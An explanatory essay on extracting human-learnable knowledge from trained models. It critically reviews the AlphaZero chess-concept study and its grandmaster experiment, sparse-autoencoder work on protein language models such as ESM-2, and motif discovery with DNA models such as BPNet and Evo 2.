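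For each position they compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred with a line that it had considered and rejected. There may be many reasons for preferring one line, but a player usually has some idea in mind that applies throughout. If the network represents that idea as a direction in its activations, the preferred line should score higher in that direction after every move. Let z_t⁺ be the activations after t moves of the preferred line, and z_t⁻ the activations after t moves of the rejected one. The method looks for a list of weights v that solves this problem:

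minimize ‖v‖₁

subject to v · z_t⁺ ≥ v · z_t⁻ for every t up to T

Here ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the weights' absolute values, and T is the length of the line. Keeping this sum small pushes most of the weights to zero, so that v describes one idea and leaves out irrelevant information. The problem is convex, so a computer can find the best solution without getting stuck on one that is only better than its neighbors. As written, the conditions allow every weight to be zero, so a working version must also require a minimum gap between the two lines.

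Suppose an activation has only three numbers and the minimum gap is 1. The preferred line's activations minus the rejected line's are (2, 1, 0) after one move and (2, −1, 3) after two. The solution is v = (0.5, 0, 0), which gives a gap of exactly 1 both times. It puts no weight on the second number, which is higher in the preferred line after one move but lower after two, or on the third, which is the same in both lines after one move.

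AlphaZero may also prefer a line because it avoids something, such as losing a piece. To find such concepts, the researchers reversed the inequality. They also added rejected lines that branched off later, after one or two moves, because each extra comparison rules out some vectors that fit by chance.

Even so, vectors that fit by chance are a serious problem. Each of the two layers Schut and colleagues used has 16,384 numbers per activation. With that many weights, some vector will nearly always satisfy a few dozen inequalities, so the method would probably return one even if the plans had nothing in common. The team accepted that many of its vectors represented known concepts or applied to only one position, and used two filters to remove them.

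### Two filters

The first filter tests whether a concept can be taught to another network. For each vector v, the researchers looked for other positions in which AlphaZero's preferred line also scored higher along v than a rejected one. These positions served as puzzles, with AlphaZero's move as the solution. The student was the most recent earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final network's top choice on fewer than 20% of the puzzles. The researchers trained it on some of the puzzles, adjusting its move probabilities toward those of the final network, and then tested it on puzzles not used in training.

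For comparison, the researchers also taught the students with random positions from AlphaZero's games. The students learned much more from the concept puzzles. After 50 rounds of practice on a small set of these puzzles, they reached a level that had taken AlphaZero between 10,000 and 250,000 training steps of self-play. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

However, students who practiced on the concept puzzles also did better on random positions than students who practiced on random positions, so some of the benefit was general. The positions selected using the vectors may have been unusually instructive, and a student could improve by studying them without learning the idea meant to connect them.

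The second filter tests for novelty. The researchers ran positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through the network and extracted the main directions in each set of activations. They then tried to rebuild v from k directions of each kind:

novelty = min ‖v − Σ βᵢhᵢ‖² − min ‖v − Σ γᵢaᵢ‖²

The h's are directions from human games, the a's are directions from AlphaZero's games, and the β's and γ's are the weights that give the smallest error. If the error is 0.5 with the human directions and 0.3 with AlphaZero's, the novelty score is 0.2. A concept passed only if its score was positive for every value of k tested. This removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the first filter. Of every 1,000 candidates, about 24 passed the first filter and 17 or 18 passed both.

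There was some reason to expect new concepts in these layers. In the earlier of the two, activations from AlphaZero's games varied in 8,269 independent directions and those from human games in 7,857, although the positions themselves varied about equally. But the filter compares games, not players' knowledge. Grandmasters may understand an idea but avoid it because it is too risky to play with limited time on the clock, and such an idea could pass the filter.

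### A bishop move and a queen sacrifice

One puzzle, from White's ninth move in the opening, shows a concept in practice. The grandmaster who tried it placed a bishop on e3, a natural move that develops a piece and helps control the center. AlphaZero preferred to put the bishop on g5 first. Black then pushes a pawn from h7 to h6 to drive the bishop away, and it retreats to e3. White seems to have wasted a move, since the bishop is on the square the grandmaster chose and Black has made an extra pawn move.

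The pawn move is a weakness because it leaves Black's king poorly protected. In one of the lines that AlphaZero calculated, White gives up the queen a few moves later for a knight and a bishop and has the better game, even though players usually count a queen as nine points and the other two pieces as six together. The same sacrifice would lose if the pawn were still on h7.

In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero makes a quiet queen move to prepare a pawn sacrifice next to its own king. The grandmaster missed this one too. Schut and colleagues describe the concept as using an opponent's weaknesses for long-term and preventive aims, often by moving pieces to better squares. They concede that it may not be clear what the two examples have in common. Their graph of how the new concept relates to known ones links it to space (how much of the board a player controls) and to recapturing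 pieces. A description this broad would fit a lot of good chess. Nobody has written a short rule for this concept like the spacing rule in the imagined yeast example.

That makes the first test, whether the knowledge is new, hard to apply. Strong players have long known how to provoke a weakness and sacrifice a queen. Schut and colleagues argue that combining such ideas in these positions is new, and one of the grandmasters called a move "something new". *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a post on the chess site Lichess, reasonably suggests that people often know the relevant idea and see it in the position, but miss an important move somewhere in the variations. A grandmaster could understand why h6 weakens the king and still not see the queen sacrifice several moves ahead. In that case, AlphaZero's advantage in this puzzle would be better calculation, which a person can't learn from a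 few examples.

This objection casts more doubt on whether the concepts are new than on whether they can be taught. Grandmasters don't become much better at calculating in an afternoon, so if their scores rose, they had probably learned something about which moves to consider.

### The grandmasters' scores

The four players were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. The researchers wanted players at the limit of human knowledge, and these four are far stronger than nearly anyone else who could have taken part. Kramnik was an unusual subject because he was also one of the researchers in the 2022 study, for which he had analyzed AlphaZero's games.

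Each player received three or four concepts, with different concepts for each player. The study had three phases, which the players completed at home:

1. For two hours, they tried to solve four puzzles for each concept.
2. For one hour, they studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's move and the continuations it had calculated.
3. For two hours, they tried to solve new puzzles for the same concepts.

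At no point did anyone tell them which puzzles belonged together or what a concept was supposed to be. Schut and colleagues say that each player saw 36 to 48 puzzles, but this counts the first set twice, so the number of different puzzles was about 24 to 32. These were the results:

| Grandmaster | Before | After | Additional puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | 5 |
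| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) | 3 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | 2 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) | 1 |

All four grandmasters improved, but the fourth solved only one more puzzle than before. The 2023 preprint put this player's final score at 44%, which fits 7 out of 16. The PNAS version lists 7 out of 15 but still gives the improvement as 6 percentage points, when it should be 9. Together, the four players found AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 puzzles before the lesson and in 24 of 51, still less than half, after it.

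Scores rose for eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. The grandmaster who studied the concept with the bishop move went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, and call it statistically significant. The average is right, but the standard error looks too small. The usual formula gives a standard error of at least about 0.32 for any set of score changes that fits both the average and the number of concepts that rose, fell or stayed the same.

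If the lesson had no effect, and each of the ten concept scores that changed was as likely to rise as to fall, at least eight would rise about one time in 18. This is suggestive evidence that the lesson helped, but each test had only four puzzles per concept, so one unusually hard puzzle can change the result for a whole concept.

The more serious weakness is that the study had no control group. By the final phase, the players had spent an hour looking at strange moves that turned out to be correct, and they might have done better simply because they had learned to expect them. The PNAS version acknowledges this but argues that players at this level look for unusual ideas anyway, so such a hint should help them less than weaker players. That's plausible, but the study can't confirm it without a control group.

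As a control, the researchers also taught the student network with random positions. They could have added a similar control for the grandmasters by including puzzles from another player's set in the final test, since each player studied different concepts. If a player had improved on their own concepts but not on the other player's, general practice would be a poor explanation. If they had improved equally on both, they had probably learned something about AlphaZero's style or about the study rather than a particular concept. The researchers had little time with the players and chose to use it to cover more concepts.

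The scoring is also less objective than it looks. An answer counted as correct if it agreed with AlphaZero. This is usually a sensible standard because AlphaZero is much stronger than any person, but a position can have two good moves, and a player who chose the other one would get no credit. The researchers filtered the puzzles before the study, although at least one flawed puzzle got through. Schut and colleagues report that they also marked an answer wrong if the player found the right move for the wrong reason. This prevents lucky guesses from counting, but someone then has to judge whether a grandmaster's explanation matches AlphaZero's plan, which AlphaZero doesn't explain in words.

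The preprint discusses a concept that the players didn't learn. Possible explanations include uneven puzzle difficulty, the concept being harder to teach, and overthinking. After seeing a series of surprising solutions, a player may overthink by expecting another strange move and rejecting an ordinary one that is right. There were too few puzzles to tell which explanation is correct.

The PNAS version differs from the preprint more in presentation than in findings. It gives the number of puzzles each player solved, where the preprint's table had only percentages, and states that a larger study would be needed to draw statistical conclusions. In the new abstract, Schut and colleagues call the human study preliminary and describe the result as a proof of concept. Both descriptions are fair, since the study had four players, who together solved eleven more puzzles than before.

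As for the second test, the effort was manageable for DeepMind. Most of the search for concepts was automatic, and the most demanding part was getting five hours from each of four elite players. But what the players learned is hard to pass on. Readers can take a formula straight from a published paper, whereas each new player has to acquire this skill by working through the puzzles. Chess players are used to learning this way, since coaches often set puzzles on a theme. Players also have a good reason to make the effort, because the rules forbid them to consult an engine during a game.

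### Learning from the games alone

The third test is whether examining the model's internals added anything. Chess and Go players had been learning from programs for years without looking at activations. They used an engine to evaluate a position, or played through its games and tried to work out why it had won. Matthew Sadler and Natasha Regan took this approach in *Game Changer* (2019), which analyzes the most prominent ideas in AlphaZero's play.

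Some evidence from Go suggests that such learning works on a large scale. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) cites a study by Shin and colleagues (2023), who found that human players broke away from traditional strategies and played better after AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol. It's hard to know how much of this came from AlphaGo's own moves, since strong Go programs also became much easier to practice with in those years. Either way, the players learned by watching and using the programs. Microscope AI would need to improve on this to be worth the extra effort.

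Schut and colleagues argue that people who study an engine's games see only what their existing concepts prepare them to see, so they wanted a method that starts from the network's concepts. This is a good argument for using activations to group positions. But the grandmasters saw only positions, moves and continuations, all of which AlphaZero produces when it plays normally. They never saw the activations, which the researchers used only to choose the puzzles.

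To find out whether opening the model mattered, researchers would have to teach a second group with puzzles chosen from AlphaZero's outputs alone. The positions on which its two versions disagreed would be a good choice, because they already tend to involve ideas that the program learned late. If the second group improved as much as the first, opening the model would have added nothing to the teaching. The student network learned more from concept puzzles than from random positions, which gives some reason to expect a difference. But random positions are a weak alternative, and no one has tried the comparison on people.

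A more recent method, BinProp, produces the written explanations that the AlphaZero study lacked, without using the engine's activations. Press and Golubev (2026), in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, compare what happens after an engine's preferred move with what happens after another move, and use a language model to search for properties that appear in only one of the two continuations. In one example, from a 2019 game between Magnus Carlsen and Viswanathan Anand, Anand pushed a pawn to d4 and Stockfish would have pushed one to c4. Press and Golubev judge an explanation by whether the pattern it describes also holds in new positions. Language models scored poorly when simply asked to explain a move, and BinProp nearly tripled their average score. It also found useful concepts in Go, draughts and shogi without any adjustment.

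Like the AlphaZero study, BinProp contrasts a good continuation with a worse one, but it describes the difference in English. This makes its concepts much easier to pass on, though the descriptions are probably biased toward ideas that people already know. A direction in AlphaZero's activations doesn't have this bias, but without a description, it's hard to tell whether the direction represents a deep idea or a collection of loosely similar positions.

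Other recent work supports the view that the later layers of chess networks are the least familiar to humans. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a 270-million-parameter transformer that plays at grandmaster level. They could read human concepts such as control of the center from its early layers with up to 85% accuracy, but from deeper layers with only 50–65% accuracy. They interpret this as a drift toward alien representations, as Olah's curve predicts for very capable models. But human concepts may also fade without new ones replacing them, because the network no longer needs to store a fact after using it to choose a move.

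The same network also gives a reason to doubt that everything a strong player has learned is deep knowledge of chess. Lomasov and colleagues point out that it plays at a rating of about 2750 in normal chess but much closer to amateur level in Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting squares. The rules for moving the pieces are the same, and a human grandmaster's understanding carries over fairly well. Some of what the network learned must therefore be shortcuts, like the orbit model's, that depend on familiar arrangements of pieces. The AlphaZero study used only standard chess, so its concepts might have the same weakness.

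There seems to be no published replication of the grandmaster study. Outsiders can't repeat it in full, because DeepMind hasn't released AlphaZero's code or games, and the players' individual answers are private. But the puzzles are public, so someone could run a study with a larger group of strong players and a control group. Researchers could also try the method on Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program based on AlphaZero's design.

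### An agent under the microscope

AlphaZero isn't the kind of model that microscope AI proposes to use, because it learned by acting and it searches before it plays. Under Hubinger's rule, its developers would have had to stop long before they had a concept to teach. The study is therefore evidence about extracting knowledge from a model, but not about safety.

The extraction method depends on AlphaZero being an agent. Every inequality in the optimization problem compares a line that the search chose with one that it rejected. A network trained to predict the next letter of a DNA sequence doesn't choose between plans, so it has no rejected plans to compare. A biologist could instead contrast natural sequences with altered ones, but she would have to decide which alterations to make, and that requires some idea of what she is looking for.

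## Protein language models: known motifs and candidate discoveries

Protein language models fit the microscope AI proposal better than AlphaZero does, because they learn only by predicting data. A protein is a chain of amino acids of 20 common kinds, usually a few hundred long. The order of the amino acids largely determines how the chain folds and what it does in a cell. Biologists have recorded the sequences of far more proteins than they have studied in a laboratory, so a model trained on those sequences might have learned biology that nobody has noticed.

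### Learning from masked amino acids

Most of this research uses ESM-2, a family of models developed at Meta. *Endowing protein language models with structural knowledge* gives their sizes as 8 million to 15 billion parameters and puts the training data at roughly 65 million sequences. The training program masks some of the amino acids in a sequence, 15% of them according to *Bingo*, a paper on predicting essential genes. The model then gives a probability for each possible amino acid at every masked position. Training reduces

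loss = −Σ log p(xᵢ | the visible amino acids)

where xᵢ is the correct amino acid at position i, and the sum covers the masked positions.

To make this loss small, the model has to learn which positions vary together. Suppose positions 12 and 80 touch when a protein folds, and a positive charge at one attracts a negative charge at the other. If a mutation reverses one charge, the two repel each other, and the protein may work badly until a second mutation reverses the other charge. Among the protein's relatives in other species, half might therefore have positive lysine at 12 and negative aspartate at 80, and the other half the reverse. If the model ignores position 80, the best it can do is assign each option at position 12 a probability of 50%, which adds ln 2, or about 0.69, to the loss. Learning the connection can reduce that amount to nearly zero.

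Biologists call this coevolution, and they used it long before language models existed. They align the sequences of related proteins and look for positions that change together, because such positions often touch. ESM-2 never receives an alignment or a structure, yet a second network, ESMFold, can predict a protein's three-dimensional shape from ESM-2's activations. *Trainable subnetworks reveal insights into structure knowledge organization in protein language models* notes that ESM-2 models that are better at filling in masked amino acids also tend to give better structures. Some people therefore wondered whether these models had learned the physics of folding.

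### A library of motifs

*Protein language models learn evolutionary statistics of interacting sequence motifs* (Zhang, Wayment-Steele et al., 2024) compares three explanations for ESM-2's success. The model might have learned the physics of protein folding, it might store a separate table of coevolving positions for each protein family, or it might store smaller tables for pairs of short fragments, which many families can share.

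The physics explanation already looked doubtful, because ESM-2 does better on proteins with many relatives in its training data, and physics works the same for a protein with no relatives. Zhang and colleagues added a test with isoforms, different versions of a protein that a cell makes from one gene. They chose 18 isoforms that lack part of a folded region, so the rest probably can't hold its usual shape. One version of human myoglobin, for example, lacks two of the protein's helices. ESMFold still predicted that the remaining part would fold as it does in the complete protein, to within about 0.8 ångströms, which is less than the width of an atom. The predicted structure left water-repelling patches exposed where the missing helices would normally sit. AlphaFold2, DeepMind's structure predictor, made the same kind of error. Nobody has measured the real shapes of these isoforms, but the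 predicted ones are physically implausible.

To compare ESM-2 with coevolution analysis, the researchers changed each position in a sequence to each of the 20 amino acids and recorded how the model's predictions shifted at every position. This produces a table in the same format as the one a standard linear model fits to an alignment. For a protein with 100 amino acids, the table has 100 × 20 × 100 × 20, or 4 million, entries. They used both tables to predict which positions far apart in the sequence touch. Across 1,431 proteins, 80% of the top predictions from ESM-2 were right, compared with 67% for the linear model. The two tables also became more alike as ESM-2 got bigger, up to about 150 million parameters.

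A masking experiment distinguished between the two remaining explanations. Zhang and colleagues hid a whole protein except for two touching segments of 11 amino acids, then gradually revealed more. Revealing the segments' neighbors restored the predicted contact about three times as effectively as revealing the same number of positions at random. The prediction often returned all at once. In the starch-binding protein SusD, ESM-2 predicted no contact between two helices with 13 neighbors revealed on the outer side of each, and the complete contact with 14. This is expected if the model recognizes a pair of motifs (short recurring patterns) and looks up how they fit together. The researchers couldn't rule out that the model has also learned whole folds, but it evidently can predict contacts without them.

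They also estimated how much storage this would take. Full tables of pairs for about 20,000 protein families, with an average length of 256, would take some 260 billion numbers. If each position interacts with only four others, the total falls to about 4 billion, close to the roughly 3 billion parameters at which ESM-2 stops improving much. The match is suggestive, but the estimate depends on round numbers.

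If Zhang and colleagues are right, ESM-2 probably contains a very large collection of local rules rather than a theory of folding, and some of those rules could be new. A rule extracted from the model might be known biology, an entry missing from a database, or a new principle that a laboratory then confirms. The results so far are divided very unevenly among these three categories.

### Rediscovered biology

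In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on each of the six layers of the smallest ESM-2 model. Each autoencoder turned a layer's 320 neurons into 10,240 features. They compared these features with 433 concepts from Swiss-Prot, a database in which curators label parts of proteins, such as binding sites and domains (sections that fold as a unit).

A match required a score above 0.5 on

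F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

Precision is the share of a feature's active positions that have the label. Simon and Zou measured recall by domain, counting a domain as found if the feature activated anywhere in it, because counting by position would penalize very specific features. For example, one feature activated on only two positions in a type of domain that is hundreds of amino acids long, but it did so in all 45 examples and nowhere else. Its recall and F1 are both 1 by domain, but would be 0.011 and about 0.02 by position. A "match" may therefore mean only that a feature picks out two positions in a domain.

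In the best layer, 2,548 features matched a concept, compared with at most 46 neurons. The gap is partly due to there being more features than neurons, as the matches make up 25% of the features and 14% of the neurons. The number of different concepts matched is more informative, at 143 for features and 15 for neurons. When Simon and Zou shuffled ESM-2's weights and repeated the analysis, hundreds of features still detected individual amino acids, but none matched a more complex concept. The matches to complex concepts must therefore depend on what ESM-2 learned in training, which is not always true of easily interpreted features in language models.

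All 143 concepts were already in Swiss-Prot, so this is rediscovery. In *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, Adams, Bai and colleagues (2025) wanted to go further, by "studying the model to study the biology". Their project, InterProt, used a 650-million-parameter ESM-2 model. Many of its features activate strongly only in one family of proteins. To learn what features might be for without first matching them to a motif database, they trained linear probes on the features to predict four properties of a protein: its local structure, its location in the cell, the temperature at which it loses its shape, and whether hamster cells can produce it. These probes did about as well as probes trained on the original activations, and usually better for local structure. The researchers could then see which features had the largest weights in each probe.

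For proteins that end up in the cell nucleus, the leading features included one that detects a known signal for sending proteins there. The signal consists of two clusters of positively charged amino acids separated by 10 to 12 others, and the feature recognizes both clusters even when the length of the gap varies. Adams and colleagues argue that if biologists hadn't known about these signals, the probe would have given them a strong hypothesis. That seems right, and it makes the method more promising for discovery than matching features to existing annotations, although someone still has to measure the property of interest for thousands of proteins first.

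For heat resistance, much of the prediction came from features that detect single amino acids, and glutamine was one of the strongest signs of low stability. Biologists had linked a lack of glutamine to heat resistance by 2003. Anyone can count the glutamines in a sequence, so interpreting the model mostly showed that this task doesn't need a model of this size.

*Protein Circuit Tracing via Cross-layer Transcoders* (Tsui, Talreja and colleagues, 2026) presents ProtoMech, which uses transcoders to trace how the smallest ESM-2 model computes its predictions. A simple classifier applied to the original model's final layer identified protein families with an average F1 of 0.92. When the researchers replaced the feed-forward blocks with transcoders, the score fell to 0.82, or 89% of the original. They then searched for the smallest set of features that could still identify each family. These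 sets averaged about 150 features, less than 1% of the total, and scored 0.73, or 79% of the original. For predicting the effects of mutations, the transcoders retained 82% of the original performance and the small feature sets retained 74%.

These circuits are small, but people can't use them without the network. The researchers kept the attention layers' original outputs, and performance dropped substantially without them.

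In one ESM-2 circuit for enzymes called protein kinases, a feature in the first layer detects the amino acid arginine. It feeds a third-layer feature for a motif of histidine, arginine and aspartate, which is part of the enzyme's active site. Two features in the fifth layer detect the sites that bind ATP, the molecule that supplies the enzyme with phosphate. Biologists already knew all of this, so the only new finding is the order in which ESM-2 puts it together, which is a fact about the model and not about kinases.

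Tsui and colleagues also used circuits to explain mutations in GB1, part of a bacterial protein that binds to antibodies. One harmful mutation replaces the tryptophan at position 43, which switches off two features that detect tryptophan. They take this as confirmation that the protein has lost a binding site, but these features should switch off whenever that tryptophan is replaced, whether or not the change is harmful. The mutation also weakened a feature for contacts between water-repelling amino acids. This is better evidence because such contacts are known to hold this protein together.

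Other projects have examined larger models. *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) covers the 3-billion-parameter ESM-2 behind ESMFold, and *Structure, Not Sequence* (2026) examines the part of ESMFold that builds the structure. Features in that part accurately locate metal-binding positions and the sulfur bridges between parts of a chain. They are less accurate for active sites and the places where other molecules bind, which are often the sites drug designers most want to find.

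### Gaps in the databases

Sometimes a feature activates on a protein that doesn't have the expected label. This normally counts as an error by the feature, but the database may be wrong instead.

Simon and Zou's feature 939 is the clearest example. It activates on a single amino acid, and in the proteins where it is strongest, this amino acid sits at the same place in a Nudix box, a short motif that helps some enzymes hold a metal ion. Swiss-Prot labels the motif in all of these proteins except one, which has the accession number B2GFH1. The sequence around the active position in B2GFH1 closely resembles the labeled motifs, so Simon and Zou suspected a missing label. They checked InterPro, a second database, and its entry for the protein lists a Nudix motif. (InterPro confirms that the motif is somewhere in the protein, not that it is at this exact position.)

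In Simon and Zou's second case, feature 436 pointed to a missing label for a domain found in protein-cutting enzymes, and again InterPro already had the label. In the third, a feature activates next to known binding sites for a sugar compound and magnesium in one bacterial enzyme. It also activates in related enzymes whose binding sites nobody has labeled, so they propose binding sites at the corresponding positions. They say this would need further work to validate.

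Two of these three cases are confirmed, and the third is a proposal. In both confirmed cases, the knowledge was missing from one database but present in another, so biologists learned nothing new about Nudix boxes. A complete database is still worth having, and a feature can be used to scan millions of sequences with little compute. But Simon and Zou don't report how often an unexpected activation indicates a missing label rather than a mistake, which curators would need to know before relying on the method.

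### Candidates without a laboratory test

InterPLM, InterProt and ProtoMech report no new biological principle that an experiment has confirmed. They and similar projects do offer candidates.

One InterProt feature responds mainly to runs of the amino acid alanine and helps predict which proteins belong in a membrane. Adams and colleagues don't know why, but they suggest it could reflect a bias in the data, a fault in the autoencoder or in ESM-2, or an undiscovered mechanism. Another feature, which detects an ATP-binding site, was the best predictor that hamster cells would fail to produce a human protein. Perhaps such proteins interfere with the cell's energy supply. This explanation would be worth testing because drug companies make many protein medicines in these cells. A 2026 study of nanobodies, small antibody fragments, found features for known sources of heat resistance and for "previously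 uncharacterized candidate stabilizing residues", meaning amino acids that may make the fragment more stable.

Some of this work uses laboratory data, mostly existing measurements. *Decoding Loss-of-Function Variants with Sparse Concept Features of ESM-2* compares features with earlier experiments that measured how well many mutants of a protein worked. Mutants lost more function when the mutation silenced a labeled feature at more positions. This is good evidence that the features track something real, though they have labels because their biology is already known.

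Attempts to design proteins have relied on predictions. Tsui and colleagues amplified the features in their circuits to generate new variants of seven proteins. For five of the seven, their best variant scored at least as high as the best from simpler transcoders that treat each layer separately, including one tie to two decimal places. The scores came from a neural network trained on earlier measurements, and nobody made the proteins. *Sparse Autoencoders in Protein Engineering Campaigns* likewise reports an increase in predicted enzyme activity.

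Besides lacking experiments, researchers can struggle to recognize which features are worth testing. Tsui and colleagues write that "our capacity to label circuits is bounded by the current state of biological knowledge", and Adams and colleagues list the same limitation. AMIR Lab's post *AI as Biology's Digital Microscope* calls such models "digital microscopes", and in it the ProtoMech team says it hopes that automated interpretation will help.

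Simon and Zou had the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet describe 1,200 features from example proteins, then use the descriptions to predict how strongly each feature would activate on other proteins. The median correlation between predicted and actual activations was 0.72. However, Claude also received database information about these proteins, so it could predict activations well from a description that named a familiar protein family. One of the features it described has no Swiss-Prot label but detects a hexapeptide beta helix, a coiled structure that biologists had named long before. So although fewer than 20% of InterPLM's features match a Swiss-Prot concept, the rest cannot be assumed to represent unknown biology.

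Some candidate motifs may be real discoveries, since many motifs are probably still unknown. According to *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model*, the main database of short functional motifs in complex organisms contained only about 350 in 2025, because finding one takes a lot of laboratory work.

Biologists could also look for motifs without a language model, by searching alignments for positions that stay the same or change together. The three extraction projects compared their features with neurons, raw activations, shuffled networks or other transcoders. These comparisons are reasonable tests of an interpretability method, but they don't show that it works better than ordinary sequence analysis. The Nudix case suggests that it may not, since InterPro, which compares sequences with known patterns, had already found that motif. Zhang and colleagues did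 compare ESM-2 with ordinary sequence analysis, and ESM-2 scored higher, 80% to 67%. But they were predicting contacts rather than looking for new motifs, and they needed only the model's inputs and outputs.

ESM-2 does worst on proteins with few known relatives. A language model should have its biggest advantage over alignment-based methods on these proteins, because there are few related sequences to align.

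## DNA models: binding rules, Evo 2 and disease variants

By 2021, researchers working on DNA, unlike those working on proteins, had already extracted a rule from a predictive model and confirmed it. Avsec, Weilert and colleagues (2021) trained the model, a small one called BPNet, to predict where four proteins bind in the genome of mouse embryonic stem cells (*Base-resolution models of transcription factor binding reveal soft motif syntax*).

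Oct4, Sox2, Nanog and Klf4 are transcription factors, proteins that attach to DNA and help turn genes on or off. Each recognizes a short DNA pattern, or motif, but copies of the motif occur by chance all over the genome, and the protein binds only some of them. Biologists suspected that binding also depends on which other motifs are nearby and how far away they are, an arrangement they call syntax. They knew of some pairs of motifs with a fixed spacing, but searches across whole genomes had rarely found looser spacing preferences, so it was unclear whether these existed.

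### How BPNet led to a spacing rule

The training data came from ChIP-nexus, an experiment in which an enzyme trims DNA up to the bound protein, showing the protein's position almost to the letter. The researchers found 147,974 stretches of 1,000 letters with clear binding by at least one of the four proteins. Most earlier models predicted only whether a protein bound somewhere in a stretch, but BPNet predicts the signal at every letter. On chromosomes it hadn't trained on, it located the peaks about as accurately as a repeat of the experiment. It was worse at predicting the total amount of binding, with a correlation of 0.62 compared with 0.94 for repeated experiments, probably because the total also depends on things outside the 1,000 letters.

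The researchers then used attribution to see what the predictions relied on. DeepLIFT follows a prediction backwards through the network and divides the credit among the input letters, giving each a score. TF-MoDISco cuts out the high-scoring parts, lines them up, groups similar ones and averages the scores in each group. The resulting motif records how much each letter contributes to predicted binding, rather than how often it occurs, as in a traditional motif.

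Of the 51 motifs that TF-MoDISco found, 18 were more than 40 letters long, and over 80% of these overlapped with known repeats. Most came from retrotransposons, virus-like sequences that have copied themselves around the genome. Every copy carries the same motifs at the same distance, so counting common arrangements will suggest a strict spacing rule even if the spacing doesn't affect binding. BPNet's scores showed which short parts of each repeat affected the predictions. Avsec and colleagues concluded that retrotransposons account for most of the strict spacings in the genome.

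The other 33 motifs looked like ordinary binding sites, and the researchers chose 11 to represent them. Several were already known, including the combined site for Oct4 and Sox2. The Nanog motif was more useful because earlier reports had disagreed about it. Five models trained on different parts of the data gave largely the same motifs.

To study spacing, the researchers used the trained model as a stand-in for an experiment. The basic idea is to put two motifs, A and B, a distance of d letters apart and compute

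cooperation(d) = predicted binding at A with B present ÷ predicted binding at A without B.

A value of 1 means that B makes no difference. A computer can move B by one letter and repeat the calculation in moments, while testing every distance in living cells would be a huge project.

The most striking result was that Nanog prefers sites spaced at multiples of about 10.5 letters. That is the length of one full turn of the DNA helix, so sites at these distances face the same side of it. The model's predictions also suggested that when proteins cooperate, one often helps the other to bind but gets little help in return.

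The second claim is easy to test by breaking each protein's motif. If A helps B but not the reverse, breaking A's motif should reduce the binding of both proteins, while breaking B's should reduce only B's binding. Avsec and colleagues used CRISPR, a gene-editing technique, to change single letters in the cells' DNA, and report that this confirmed the directional cooperation. But changing a letter can disable a motif without moving it, so these edits tested the direction of cooperation more directly than they tested the 10.5-letter rule.

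*MEPP*, a later paper, supports the spacing with a different kind of analysis, which measures how the position of one motif correlates with binding at another. In more than three million sequences around Nanog motifs, Sox2 motifs also mattered most at intervals of about 10 letters. This makes the rule more credible, though it also means that biologists might have found it without a neural network. However, the pattern was harder to see in a simple count of Sox2 motifs at each distance, and nobody seems to have been looking for it in this form before BPNet.

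BPNet is one of the best results so far for microscope AI because the model only predicts, the helical rule was unexpected, and a biologist can remember and use the rule without running a model. But the researchers didn't have to work out what any hidden layer represented. Attribution used the network's internals only to score letters of the input, and the spacing study needed only inputs and outputs. The researchers also didn't extract everything BPNet had learned. A simple model that used BPNet's final layer predicted how access to the DNA would change after cells lost Oct4 or Sox2 better than one that used the list of motifs.

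Other groups have since made this kind of extraction fairly routine. Researchers trained BPNet models on human data for *JASPAR 2026*, the new edition of a reference database of motifs, and used the same two tools to obtain 353 motifs for 240 transcription factors. They kept only those with supporting evidence from experiments outside cells. *Interpreting regulatory mechanisms of Hippo signaling through a deep learning sequence model* uses BPNet to find combined binding sites for proteins that act together in mouse stem cells.

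*ChromBPNet*, a successor to BPNet, predicts which stretches of DNA are open to proteins. Its motifs reduce to a list of 41 to 60 for each of five human cell lines. This gives some reason to hope that the local rules in cells are few enough for people to learn, although the rules for combining the motifs are harder to learn.

### Evo 2 and its features

BPNet's designers started with a question and collected data to answer it. Evo 2 is closer to the original proposal, in which researchers train a general predictor first and then see what it has learned. The Arc Institute, a nonprofit research organization, built the model with Nvidia, Stanford and others, and Brixi, Durrant and colleagues describe it in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*. Evo 2 learned to predict the next letter in DNA from bacteria, plants, animals and other organisms. The larger version has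 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion letters, and the smaller has 7 billion and was trained on 2.4 trillion. Both can take in up to a million letters at once.

A simple way to see what the model has picked up is to change a letter and compute

score = log p(changed sequence) − log p(original sequence).

A very negative score suggests that evolution rarely allows the change. Evo 2 gives such scores to mutations in the three letters that start a gene. Inside genes, its scores repeat in a three-letter pattern, because DNA encodes each amino acid with three letters and the last one often matters least. It also distinguishes species that use different signals to end a gene. For ciliates, a group of single-celled organisms, it needed 4,000 to 8,000 letters of context to do this. All of this is textbook biology, but the training data had no labels for it.

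Goodfire then trained a BatchTopK sparse autoencoder on the activations of layer 26, using a billion letters of DNA. The team chose this layer because it seemed to contain most of the features they cared about. An outside benchmark, *GUANinE v1.1 reveals complementarity of supervised and genomic language models*, later found that layer 26 of the smaller model was also the most useful for prediction.

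To give the features names, the team used what it calls contrastive feature search. It took sequences that contain a known element, such as a particular kind of gene, and looked for features that were more active there than elsewhere. These are the main features that Brixi and colleagues report:

| What activates the feature | How the team checked it |
|---|---|
| Prophages, which are viral sequences inside bacterial genomes | Compared it with labeled prophages in the bacterium *E. coli* |
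| Exons (the parts of a gene that cells keep in its final message), introns (the parts they cut out) and the boundaries between them | Compared them with human gene maps, then applied them to the woolly mammoth genome, which was not in the training data |
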